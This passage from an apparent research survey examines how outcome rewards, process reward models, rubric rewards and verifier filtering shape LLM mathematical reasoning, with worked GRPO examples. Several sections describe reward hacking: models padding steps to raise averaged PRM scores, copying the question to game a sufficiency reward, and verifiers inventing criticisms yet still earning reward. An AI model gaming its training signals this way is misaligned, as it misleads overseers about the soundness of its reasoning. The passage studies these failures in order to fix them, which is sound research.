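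An example from Xie and colleagues shows the difficulty. A model subtracts 212 from 2121 in base 3 and gets the right answer, 1202. The PRM trained on the original labels scored the step that converts 212 to 23 at 40 out of 100, while the two improved PRMs scored it at about 90. Xie and colleagues present this as a correct step that the first PRM wrongly penalised. As printed, however, the step equates 2 × 3² + 1 × 3 + 1, which is 22, with 18 + 3 + 2, which is 23. This may be a misprint, but if the model wrote it, the solution reaches the right answer through a false equation, and the lowest score was the most accurate.

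In the other main example, a model treats 481 as prime, although it equals 13 × 37. The score for that step fell from 89 to 43 after the judge's corrections and to 36 after repeated training. This is a clear improvement, but the solution's final answer was wrong, so the example does not show whether the method helps catch flawed steps when the final answer is right.

Gadetsky and colleagues look for the first error in a solution without using step labels or reference answers. They insert a plus sign after each step before a possible first error and a minus sign after the error itself, then measure the probability a language model assigns to those signs. Suppose the probability of a plus sign is 0.9 after step 1, 0.8 after step 2 and 0.3 after step 3. The score for a first error at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50, where 0.7 is the probability of a minus sign after that step. The scores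 are 0.10 for a first error at step 1, 0.18 for step 2 and about 0.22 for no error, so step 3 is the most plausible location.

The language model scores about 13 solutions together, so that the verdict on one can inform the verdict on the next. The PRM then learns to choose error positions that get a high joint score. But the joint score may also be high if every solution gets the same verdict, such as "no error". Gadetsky and colleagues therefore add a penalty when more than three quarters of the verdicts are at either extreme, with the error at the first step or no error.

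Scoring solutions together made a large difference. The same language model averaged an F1 of about 37 when it scored each solution separately, compared with about 48 for the trained PRM. On Omni-MATH, the share of errors located rose from 19 to 34 percent. But the PRM passed only 48 percent of the sound solutions there, so it may have rejected some flawed solutions for reasons largely unrelated to their flaws.

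This PRM doesn't rely on a program to check answers, so it avoids the main fault of Monte Carlo labels. The language model may still recognise a right answer and score the steps higher. The researchers could test this by reporting results separately for flawed solutions with right answers, or by hiding the answers during scoring.

*The Weakest Link Tells It All* assumes that a solution is wrong if any step is wrong. Its PRM learns only from whether the final answer is right, like the version that drifted towards the last prefix. To prevent the drift, the researchers replace the highest error estimate with an average that gives more weight to higher estimates. If the estimates for three prefixes are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.8, the weighted average is 0.66 at the setting used in the main tests. All three estimates affect the average, so training pushes the PRM to make useful estimates for each prefix.

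With the same training solutions and base model, this method scored 40.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 27.8 for ordinary Monte Carlo labels. It also needs no completions, which saves a lot of computing. But it makes the problem of flawed solutions with right answers worse in one respect, because it trains the PRM to treat every prefix of such a solution as free of errors, including those that contain the flaw. The researchers acknowledge that such solutions break their assumption.

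In a separate experiment, they avoided the problem by labelling 30,000 solutions from PRM800K according to whether humans had found an error anywhere in each one. The labels did not show where the errors were. With a suitable setting for the weighted average, the PRM trained on these labels scored almost as well as one trained on all the step labels. Labels for whole solutions may therefore be enough, provided they are based on the reasoning rather than the answer.

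PRM800K has few solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, so this experiment does not show how well the method would learn from them. Mang and colleagues had people check 859 right-answer solutions, of which 304 are flawed. That set would be more useful for testing this, but it is far smaller than the 30,000 solutions used here.

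## What rewarding these solutions does to a model in training

An outcome reward gives a flawed solution with a correct final answer the same reward as a sound one. It also penalises flawed solutions that end in a wrong answer, so its overall effect on a policy model depends on how often flawed reasoning reaches the correct answer.

### The case for outcome rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that outcome rewards make sound reasoning more likely even though nobody checks the steps. They study group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a training method in which the model writes a group of solutions to each problem. Each solution's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes solutions with a positive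 advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

The argument depends on sound reasoning reaching the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does, so that a is greater than b. It also depends on the group being large enough to give reliable averages and containing both right and wrong answers.

If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is sa + (1 − s)b. With σ for the standard deviation, the expected advantages in a large group are:

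- sound solutions: (1 − s)(a − b)/σ
- flawed solutions: −s(a − b)/σ

Sound solutions earn an average reward of a, and flawed solutions earn a lower average, b. The group's average reward is a weighted average of a and b, so it lies between them. Sound solutions therefore have a positive advantage on average, and flawed solutions have a negative one. Dividing by σ changes the size of each advantage but not its sign.

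The first premise is hard to dispute, because sound solutions almost always end in the right answer. But the theorem is about an average over all flawed solutions, including those with wrong answers, so it doesn't imply that training discourages the flawed solutions with right answers.

### A group of eight solutions

For example, if four of eight solutions have the right answer, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

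| Solutions | Number | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Flawed, right answer | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Flawed, wrong answer | 4 | 0 | −1 |

The six flawed solutions have an average advantage of (2 − 4)/6, or −0.33, so training discourages flawed reasoning on average, as the theorem predicts. But it reinforces the two flawed solutions that reach the right answer as much as the two sound ones.

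If a group has no sound solutions, training reinforces only flawed ones. When two solutions reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and the other six reach wrong answers, each of the two gets an advantage of +1.73, which is larger than before because right answers are rarer. Groups with no sound solutions are common on hard problems. When 5 percent of a model's solutions are sound, about two thirds of groups of eight contain none.

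When all eight answers are right, all the rewards are equal, so the group does not train the model to favor one solution over another, even if half of them are flawed.

The pressure towards sound reasoning also weakens as b, the rate at which flawed solutions reach the right answer, rises. In the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues, b was 22 percent. If we treat all the solutions as one group, the average advantage is +0.73 for sound solutions and −0.89 for flawed ones. On the OpenMathReasoning problems of Guo and colleagues, where b was 85 percent, the figures are only +0.28 and −0.32. On their IMO problems, an outcome reward would have reinforced 13 solutions, all of them flawed.

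Training on many different problems should help, because training reinforces a method only if it succeeds more often than the model's other attempts. Striking out a shared digit fails on nearly every fraction, so a model trained on a wide range of fractions would get less reward for doing it. Varied problems don't discourage harmless slips or missing justifications, because these never make the final answer wrong.

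### Counting only sound right answers

Wen and colleagues tested their argument with CoT-Pass@K, a stricter form of pass@N (CoT stands for "chain of thought"). It counts a problem as solved only if at least one of K solutions has both a right answer and correct reasoning. If D of G sampled solutions meet both conditions, the chance that a random draw of K solutions from the G includes at least one of those D is 1 − C(G − D, K)/C(G, K), where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. For two solutions drawn from the group of eight above, pass@N is 79 percent and CoT-Pass@K is 46 percent.

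They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after training on outcome rewards. Under the ordinary measure, the original model caught up with the trained one as K grew, and sometimes overtook it. Other researchers had taken this pattern as a sign that outcome training only makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already write. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. Its advantage was less apparent on MATH and AMC problems, and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

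One of the original model's solutions shows what the stricter measure removes. Each vertex of a regular octagon is coloured red or blue at random, and the task is to find the probability that some rotation moves every blue vertex to where a red one had been. The model counted 1, 8, 20, 40 and 46 suitable colourings with zero to four blue vertices, which gives the correct total of 115 out of 256. The true counts are 1, 8, 28, 56 and 22, so three of the model's counts were wrong but the errors cancelled. That would be a remarkable coincidence unless some information about the total had influenced the counts. The problem is from AIME 2024 and may have been in the model's training data. AIME 2025 appeared after that data ended, so the results on that contest are stronger evidence.

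Wen and colleagues also repeated the training and tracked the share of right answers that had correct reasoning. This share rose steadily, and the stricter score on AIME 2024 improved within the first 20 training steps. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, but a substantial part of those solutions still had flawed reasoning. By then many groups contained only right answers, so the outcome reward provided almost no further training signal.

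All these results depend on a model judge with 8 billion parameters. It gave three verdicts on each solution, and Wen and colleagues report results under three rules, which accept a solution if it passed at least once, at least twice or all three times. They checked hard cases by hand and found that at least one rule always gave the correct classification. This is a weak test, because whenever the verdicts disagree, the most lenient and strictest rules give opposite results and one of them has to be right. The check therefore shows only that the judge was never unanimously wrong on those cases. As with pass@N, the judge's mistakes also add up as K grows.

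If the judge misses flaws equally often in both models' solutions, its mistakes probably don't explain the whole gap on AIME. They could explain more of it if outcome training taught the model to write flawed solutions that look more convincing. The earlier experiment by Uesato and colleagues, which relied on human raters, pointed to a gap in the opposite direction. But it compared outcome training with imitation of human solutions, while Wen and colleagues started from a base model that had not learned from such demonstrations.

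### When a correct step pays off

A complete, sound solution nearly always reaches the correct answer, but a model that takes a correct first step may not finish the solution. If it usually fails to finish, a shortcut can earn more reward.

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analyse this problem mathematically. In their simplified model, the language model already has a fixed set of skills and chooses one at each step. A checker then accepts or rejects the final output, and training uses only accepted outputs. For each choice, they define a "task-advantage ratio":

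chance of acceptance if the model makes this choice / chance of acceptance if it makes another

Training makes the choice more likely if the ratio is above 1 and less likely if it is below 1. If the ratio is 1, as it would be for a harmless slip, the expected change is zero.

Training provably finds the correct sequence if, at every step, the correct choice has a clear advantage and every wrong choice has a disadvantage. This must hold for every version of the model at least as likely as the original to make the correct choices. Under these conditions, the number of training rounds required grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

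The size of the advantage depends on how easily the model recovers from a wrong choice. If a wrong choice halves the chance of acceptance, the ratio for the correct choice is 2. If the model still succeeds 90 percent as often after a wrong choice, the ratio is only about 1.1, and the theorem's limit on training time becomes five times as long. Outcome rewards therefore put less pressure on a model to avoid errors if it is good at repairing them.

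The advantage can also be extremely small. In one of their problems, the model must learn which of d bits to multiply together, where each bit is 1 or −1. Every wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time, and a correct choice about one bit helps only if all the other choices are correct too. For a model that starts by choosing at random, the ratio exceeds 1 by only 1/2^(d − 1), which is about 1/500,000 for 20 bits.

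Another of their examples shows how a poor starting model can settle on the wrong steps. The prompt is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the model then writes two digits. The checker always accepts "1, 1", but accepts "2, 2" only when the prompt is 1. Let p be the chance that the model writes 1 at each step. If it writes 1 first, it succeeds with probability p. If it writes 2 first, it must write 2 again and the prompt must be 1, so it succeeds with probability (1 − p)/2. Writing 1 first is more likely to succeed only if p is above 1/3.

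Barzilai and colleagues prove that the model learns the correct rule if p starts above 1/3. If p starts below 1/3, the model learns to write "2, 2" and is right only half the time. The result depends on pooling accepted outputs from both prompts. If training used equal numbers from each, at least half of the accepted outputs would be "1, 1", and the model would not settle on "2, 2". The practical lesson for developers is to keep sampling on problems where shortcuts fail, even if accepted solutions are rare there.

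*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) also shows theoretically that the choice of training problems matters. It studies a very small model that has to follow paths through a graph and cannot solve the task without writing intermediate steps. The paper proves that outcome rewards teach the model a general step-by-step method if enough of the training examples need only a few steps. Without those simple examples, learning becomes infeasible.

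### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

Many real tasks can be solved without written reasoning, and on those tasks outcome rewards give the model little incentive to write anything useful. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 puzzles and other reasoning tasks and measured two properties of its reasoning.

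The first measure is causal importance. The researchers cut the reasoning off at successive points, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer differed from the probability after the full reasoning. A score near zero means the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason. The second measure is sufficiency. The researchers removed explicit statements of the answer and asked another model to work it out from the reasoning, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

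Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On matrix puzzles, for example, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results.

Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, this worked about as well as training with reasoning. On the other tasks, accuracy was about 18 points higher when the model was trained with reasoning. On the low-scoring tasks, the written steps seem to have been largely unnecessary for reaching the answer, so their quality had little effect on the reward.

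Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is valid. A solution that strikes out the 6s in 16/64 could score well on both, since the answer depends on the cancellation and a reader can recover 1/4 from it. Detailed steps can also contain errors. In one of the paper's own examples of improved reasoning, the model crops a matrix and correctly gets "5 8" as the first row, but then lists that row as "5 5" in the final matrix, though this may be a misprint.

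The starting model mattered here too. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which causal importance and sufficiency had both been close to zero, and trained the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini before outcome training. With 64 examples, final causal importance was about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without them, and sufficiency was about 0.65, compared with below 0.1. Final accuracy also improved. Adding either measure to the reward, one of several reward designs meant to prevent this problem, raised the scores without any examples.

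### Putting a step verifier in the reward

A step verifier can distinguish sound from flawed right answers, but training will amplify any flaws that it passes. Agrawal and colleagues show this for a common form of training that maximises the verifier's score while penalising the policy model for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The best policy under this objective has a simple form:

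new probability of a step ∝ original probability × exp(score/β)

The exponential makes small differences in score matter. In the invented example below, the original model has three possible next steps, and a PRM gives a flawed one the highest score.

| Next step | Original probability | PRM score | New probability, β = 0.2 | New probability, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 30% | 0.85 | 63% | 29% |
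| Flawed, but passed by the PRM | 10% | 0.95 | 34% | 71% |
| Flawed and caught by the PRM | 60% | 0.10 | 3% | 0% |

With the stronger penalty, training doubles the probability of the sound step but more than triples that of the flawed step the PRM missed. With the weaker penalty, the missed flawed step becomes the most likely. If the PRM had also scored that step 0.10, the sound step would have reached 95 percent with β = 0.2.

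The same formula shows how far an outcome reward can improve reasoning on a single problem. The reward multiplies the probability of every solution with a right answer by the same factor, so the ratio of flawed to sound solutions among them doesn't change. In the group of eight, the share of sound solutions could rise from 25 percent towards 50 percent as wrong answers disappeared, but no higher. Any further improvement would have to come from what the model learned on other problems.

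Adding a pass-or-fail verifier raises this ceiling. As the penalty becomes very weak, the policy model writes only solutions that pass, in their original proportions. Best-of-N approaches the same limit as N grows. If the verifier raises no false alarms, the earlier formula for that limit reduces to s / (s + (1 − s)f).

In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, 48 percent of the solutions with correct final answers to Omni-MATH problems were sound. The table applies the formula to a similar pool, from which an answer checker has already removed solutions with wrong answers, and gives the chance that best-of-N selects a sound solution.

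| Solutions sampled (N) | Verifier passes half of flawed solutions | Verifier passes a tenth of flawed solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 48% |
| 2 | 60% | 70% |
| 4 | 65% | 86% |
| 8 | 65% | 90% |
| No limit | 65% | 90% |

The weaker verifier reaches its ceiling after about four samples, and more sampling gains almost nothing.

Like the earlier formula, these figures assume a verifier that cannot rank the solutions it passes. They also assume that the samples are independent and, less realistically, that every problem has the same share of sound solutions. If 96 percent of solutions were sound on half the problems and none on the rest, the average would still be 48 percent. But the weaker verifier's ceiling would fall from 65 to 49 percent, because half the problems would have no sound solutions to select.

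Training also changes f. If a model learned to reproduce the passing solutions perfectly, all its remaining flaws would be of kinds that the verifier passes, so f would be 1 and running the same verifier again would remove nothing. A verifier's miss rate can therefore be much higher after training than on the original model's solutions.

Agrawal and colleagues tested the effect of missing fewer flaws by training a small Qwen model separately with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and with PRISM, their retrained version of that PRM. With PRISM, the model's accuracy was higher on GSM8K (42.5 percent versus 31.2) and AMC (9.6 percent versus 3.6), slightly higher on MATH, and slightly lower on Minerva and the olympiad problems. These scores measure only final answers, so they don't show whether the model trained with PRISM also reasoned more soundly.

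### Fine-tuning on solutions filtered by answer

A model can also learn flawed reasoning through fine-tuning, in which developers train it to imitate written solutions. Often a language model writes these solutions and a program keeps only the ones with right answers. Wang and colleagues warn that a model trained on such data may learn the answers without learning how to solve the problems. In self-training, where a model learns from its own filtered solutions over several rounds, flaws from one round can carry over into the next.

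Guo and colleagues raise the same concern about OpenMathReasoning, a dataset that developers use for fine-tuning. However, they say they used DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to generate the solutions they checked, so their figure of 42 percent flawed may not apply to the solutions in the dataset itself. Neither group trained a model to see how much harm the flawed solutions do.

The most direct comparison comes from a researcher outside the PRM group led by Zhang and colleagues. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers*, trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on its own GSM8K solutions for five rounds. One version kept every solution with the right answer. Another also required the solution to pass three automatic checks:

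- At least 80 percent of the calculations that a program could read had to be correct.
- Quantities could not change sharply without explanation.
- Values had to make sense, so a number of people could not be negative or fractional.

The table gives accuracy before and after training. The model did not train on any MATH problems.

| Solutions kept | GSM8K, start | GSM8K, best round | GSM8K, round 5 | MATH, start | MATH, round 5 |
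|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at random per problem | 80.5% | 82.1% | 73.2% | 45.5% | 41.4% |
| All with the most common answer | 80.5% | 86.1% | 85.1% | 45.5% | 48.0% |
| All with the right answer | 80.5% | 86.6% | 85.8% | 45.5% | 46.2% |
| Right answer and all checks passed | 80.5% | 91.0% | 91.0% | 45.5% | 51.2% |

Filtering by final answer stopped improving the model after the third round, while the version with extra checks improved in every round. The final gap of 5.2 points on GSM8K is too large to be explained by the choice of test questions.

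The improvement may not have come from removing flawed reasoning. The checks rejected 34 percent of the solutions with right answers, and Zhang calls the rejected ones lucky guesses. In Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, human experts found flaws in only 3.5 percent of the GSM8K solutions with right answers. Other models produced those solutions, but most of the solutions rejected here must have been sound unless this model was far more prone to flawed reasoning.

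The pass rates also look odd for a filter that catches badly reasoned solutions. The three checks individually passed 84, 87 and 92 percent of solutions with correct answers. If their failures were unrelated, about 67 percent would pass all three, and 66 percent did. We would expect a higher figure if the same poor solutions tended to fail several checks.

The checks may have helped for another reason, for instance by favouring short solutions with clearly written calculations. A version of the experiment that dropped a random 34 percent of the solutions with correct answers would show how much the smaller dataset mattered. Another that dropped only solutions in which people had confirmed flaws would test the main claim. Such flaws are rarest in GSM8K, so the same experiment on olympiad problems would be more informative.

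Filtering by answer can also discard useful reasoning. *Hint Tuning* (2026) got much better results from training on 1,000 solutions than from training on only the 421 with correct answers. The researchers suggest that the filter removed long attempts at difficult problems, in which the model broke the problem into parts and corrected itself. The full set was also more than twice as large, which may explain part of the difference.

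*Self-Training Meets Consistency* (2024) filters solutions more strictly by also testing whether a model's reasoning leads to right answers on follow-up questions. The method allows a few wrong follow-up answers because requiring a perfect score could drastically reduce the amount of training data. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025) instead adds the model's confidence in its reasoning to the reward for a right answer. This improved both the answers and the reasoning. The model trained on answers alone was significantly less accurate in its reasoning than in its answers, and on multiple-choice questions it often misjudged some of the options but still picked the right one.

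## Rewarding sound reasoning instead

An outcome reward reinforces a flawed solution whenever its final answer is right. To try to avoid this, a designer can add a verifier's step scores to the outcome reward, or use the scores only to choose which solutions the model trains on. The designer can also have a verifier mark whole solutions against a rubric for the problem, or train a verifier whose criticisms go through a second check.

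*Beyond Correctness* gives an example of what these designs have to deal with. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and may be too heavy or too light. The task is to find the fewest weighings on a balance scale needed to identify it. The model's solution starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. The second pair should already be 5 grams heavier, so seeing which side sinks reveals little about which coin is fake. The model still draws conclusions from this weighing and gives the right answer, two weighings. A sound method is to weigh the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3-gram coin, and then the 2- and 3-gram coins against the 5-gram coin.

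### How each design treats the same solutions

The table shows the designs applied to the earlier group of eight solutions, using GRPO, an accurate verifier, and invented step scores and rubric marks. The average step score is 1 for the sound solutions, 0.75 for the flawed ones with right answers and 0.5 for those with wrong answers. The rubric marks are 10, 4 and 2 out of 10, respectively.

| Reward | Advantage: sound, right answer (2) | Advantage: flawed, right answer (2) | Advantage: flawed, wrong answer (4) |
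|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Half outcome, half average step score | +1.17 | +0.81 | −0.99 |
| Outcome, after a filter keeps two right and two wrong answers | +1.00 | Left out | −1.00 (two left out) |
| Rubric marks | +1.68 | −0.15 | −0.76 |
| Pass or fail for the whole solution | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

Adding step scores gives correct answers with flawed reasoning a lower reward than those with sound reasoning, but training still reinforces the flawed ones because their reward is above the group's average. The filter leaves them out, so training neither encourages nor discourages them. The rubric discourages them only slightly because it gives partial credit. If it gave them 5 marks instead of 4, their advantage would be slightly positive.

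If the verifier misses the flaw, every design treats the flawed solution like a sound one. The designs differ more when the verifier raises a false alarm on a sound solution. With a mixed reward, the right answer usually keeps the solution's advantage positive. The filter may leave the solution out, which wastes it but does no other harm. Rubrics and pass-or-fail verdicts discourage flaws most strongly, but false alarms also damage them most, because they can give a sound solution a negative advantage, and training then makes sound reasoning less likely.

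### Adding step scores to the outcome reward

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used GRPO to train a Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters on a process reward, an outcome reward and three weighted averages of the two. The process reward is the share of a solution's steps that match the calculations in GSM8K's reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,319 problems and, for some of the resulting models, the validity of the reasoning on 45.

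| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% | Not reported |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% | 40% |

The process reward alone gave the most right answers but the least valid reasoning. These results contradict the claim in the paper's abstract that it led to more valid steps. Solutions from the model trained this way differed in length from the reference solutions by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the outcome-trained model. They also often contradicted themselves, which can happen because a reward for individual steps does not require the steps to be consistent with each other.

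The mixture with 90 percent process reward looks like a good compromise, but Palandye and colleagues trained each model only once. They also compared reasoning on only 45 problems. It was valid on 27 with that mixture and 18 with the outcome reward, so the difference could be chance.

The process reward in this experiment also isn't independent of the answer, because the last calculation in a GSM8K reference solution usually gives the answer. The reward can also penalise a sound solution that takes a different route. In one problem, a model has to find the perimeter of a rectangle measuring 20 by 15 feet. If the reference doubles each side and adds 40 to 30, a solution that adds 20 to 15 and doubles the result matches only the final 70.

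*Beyond Correctness* tested a mixed reward that uses a learned PRM instead of reference steps. The mixed reward is the outcome reward plus 0.8 times the PRM's average score over the solution. Accuracy was lower than with the outcome reward alone for all three starting models. Responses grew longer and more repetitive, and the model's choice of words soon became almost completely predictable.

Averaging explains why longer responses can receive higher rewards. If one of four steps is wrong, the average score is 0.75 when the PRM judges every step correctly. Adding six trivial but correct steps raises it to 0.9 without fixing the error. Taking the lowest step score would remove this incentive, but would make each false alarm more harmful.

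A mixed reward can also target properties other than correctness. Yu and colleagues added either causal importance or sufficiency to the outcome reward. Rewarding either one generally improved both, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone.

Sufficiency requires another model to reach the same answer from the reasoning whether or not it also sees the question, so a model could cheat by copying the question into its reasoning. Yu and colleagues therefore scored the reasoning again after removing paraphrases of the question, and still found an improvement. On tasks where the starting model almost never succeeded, the extra reward didn't reliably raise accuracy, because it gives no information about how to solve the task.

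This reward should discourage miracle steps, because a reader who isn't shown the answer cannot recover it from a failed derivation. But neither measure tests whether the steps are valid, so cancelling the 6s in 16/64 could still earn the full reward.

### Using step scores only as a filter

*Beyond Correctness* mainly proposes keeping the outcome reward and using the PRM to choose which solutions the model trains on. The policy model generates more solutions than it needs, and the method sorts them by whether the final answer is right. It keeps the right-answer solutions with the highest average step scores. One version picks wrong-answer solutions at random, and another keeps those with the lowest step scores. The method also marks down solutions that have only one step or too many.

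Because the PRM's score isn't part of the reward, a model gains less by padding its solutions to raise that score. It still has some incentive to pad, since a padded solution is more likely to pass the filter. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

| Starting model | Outcome reward | Step scores added | Filter on right answers | Filter on all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
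| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Filtering only the right answers beat the outcome reward for all three models, but filtering the wrong answers too was worse than the outcome reward for Llama. The PRM was trained on Qwen's solutions, so its scores for Llama's solutions were probably less reliable. A weaker PRM with 1.5 billion parameters still gave 51.0 percent with the larger Qwen model, so the method doesn't seem to need an especially good verifier.

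The filter is less precise than these gains might suggest. A Claude model judged that 26 percent of right answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B had flawed reasoning. Dropping the lowest-scoring half of the right answers removed 66 percent of the flawed solutions, while dropping half at random would have removed 50 percent. These figures imply that the filter also removed about 44 percent of the sound solutions, and that 18 percent of the solutions it kept were flawed.

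The method also has the least effect on problems where flawed right answers are most common. It tries to keep equal numbers of right and wrong answers. If it keeps four solutions out of eight and only two have the right answer, it keeps both, however low their step scores. On a hard problem where every right answer is flawed, the model may therefore train on the same flawed solutions as before. A minimum score for right answers would fix this, but it would leave some problems with no right answers to learn from.

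Claude Sonnet 4.6 found flawed reasoning behind 8 percent of the right answers from the outcome-trained model and 6 percent from the model trained with the filter. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take about 2,500 right answers from each model. The researchers also report that completions sampled from the filtered model's steps reached the right answer more often. But Monte Carlo labelling uses the same measure, so this result doesn't show that the steps were sound.

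### Marking solutions against a rubric

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward completely. They drew 10,000 problems at random from the Polaris dataset and dropped those that Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong, which left about 9,000. Gemini then wrote a 10-point rubric for each problem. The researchers told it to accept any valid method and to give marks for specific actions, such as stating a theorem's conditions or proving that no other solutions exist.

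Next, Gemini marked solutions written by a small model and by Gemini itself. When people checked 1,320 of its marks, they found 12 too high and 7 too low. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model to reproduce Gemini's marks, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward was lower the further the model's mark was from Gemini's.

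They then trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps with the same settings. One received a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, while the other received the rubric model's score as its reward. The rubric model had been better than the PRM they tested at detecting right answers reached through flawed reasoning, though it was far from perfect.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the outcome-trained model produced at least one verified solution in 1,024 attempts for 26.7 percent of problems (8), and the rubric-trained model did so for 62.6 percent (about 19). A verified solution has the right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepts. The share of problems with at least one right answer, whatever the reasoning, also rose from about 58 to 84 percent. The rubric-trained model was therefore much better at finding right answers and more likely to support them with acceptable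 reasoning. The researchers found similar trends on the other three problem sets and with an 8-billion-parameter model.

The rubric-trained model also made 71 percent fewer miracle steps, and cases of neglected preconditions fell from 232 to 113, but harmless errors became more common. Replacing unexplained jumps with harmless errors is an improvement because a reader can correct a harmless error more easily than supply a missing derivation.

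But these counts leave out every solution that Gemini gave full marks. Mang and colleagues reason that a rubric reward can't correct flaws in such solutions. That is true, but training on the reward would also be expected to preserve or increase those flaws. The counts therefore show that the model made fewer of the errors the rubric can detect.

The result is less favourable on their human labels, which come from the check of Gemini as a judge. In that check, each model wrote four solutions per question.

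| | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 403 | 457 |
| Sound, according to humans | 251 | 304 |
| Flawed, according to humans | 152 (38%) | 153 (33%) |
| Flawed, according to Gemini | 185 (46%) | 204 (45%) |

The rubric-trained model wrote 53 more sound solutions, an increase of 21 percent, but no fewer solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning. The share of right answers with flawed reasoning fell by only about four percentage points, which could be chance. This comparison may understate the improvement, because the rubric-trained model probably answered more of the hard problems, where flaws are common. The rubric reward also seems to have made the flaws less serious.

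### How far the rubric results depend on Gemini

Gemini selected the problems, wrote the rubrics, graded the training solutions and judged the final results. If it consistently overlooks some kind of gap in reasoning, its rubrics may omit it, the reward model will learn to ignore it, and the final evaluation will miss it too. The reported improvement would then look larger than it is.

The human labels offer some protection against this, although the annotators could use language models too. Gemini wrongly flagged 17 percent of the rubric-trained model's sound solutions and 16 percent of the outcome-trained model's, so these errors didn't favour the rubric-trained model. It missed 1 flawed solution from the rubric-trained model and 8 from the outcome-trained model. Over 1,024 attempts, these misses would inflate the outcome-trained model's score more, so bias in the judge is unlikely to explain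 the AIME result.

To separate the value of the rubric from the value of learning from Gemini, the researchers would need a version without rubrics. Mang and colleagues say this would be too expensive, since having Gemini score about 10 solutions of 20 steps each would take 200 calls per problem. But Gemini already marked whole solutions to create the training data. The researchers could have asked for the same marks without showing it the rubrics, with no extra calls. Using one company's model to write the rubrics and another's to judge the results would help answer the other question.

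### Checking the verifier's criticisms

A verifier can give a solution the right score for the wrong reason. Shao and colleagues noticed this while training DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes and checks proofs in ordinary language. Their verifier lists the problems it finds and gives the proof 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, or 0 if it has a fatal flaw. At first they rewarded the verifier for matching scores from human experts, so it could earn the full reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly, even if it had invented the error it reported.

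They therefore used expert ratings of a sample of the verifier's analyses to train a meta-verifier, which judges whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward then became its scoring accuracy multiplied by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented criticism could reduce the reward to zero. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of scoring accuracy. These ratings came from the same meta-verifier used in the reward, so some of the rise may come from the verifier learning to suit the meta-verifier rather than from better analyses.

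The proof-writing model also has to assess its own work, so it follows each proof with an analysis that ends in a score. The verifier's score for the proof makes up 76 percent of the reward. The other 24 percent depends on how close the model's own score is to the verifier's and on the quality of the analysis. The table shows the reward if the analysis's quality rating is always 1.

| Proof | Verifier's score | Model's own score | Reward |
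|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Minor gap | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Minor gap | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw, caught | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw, caught | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Fatal flaw, missed | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Fatal flaw, missed | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

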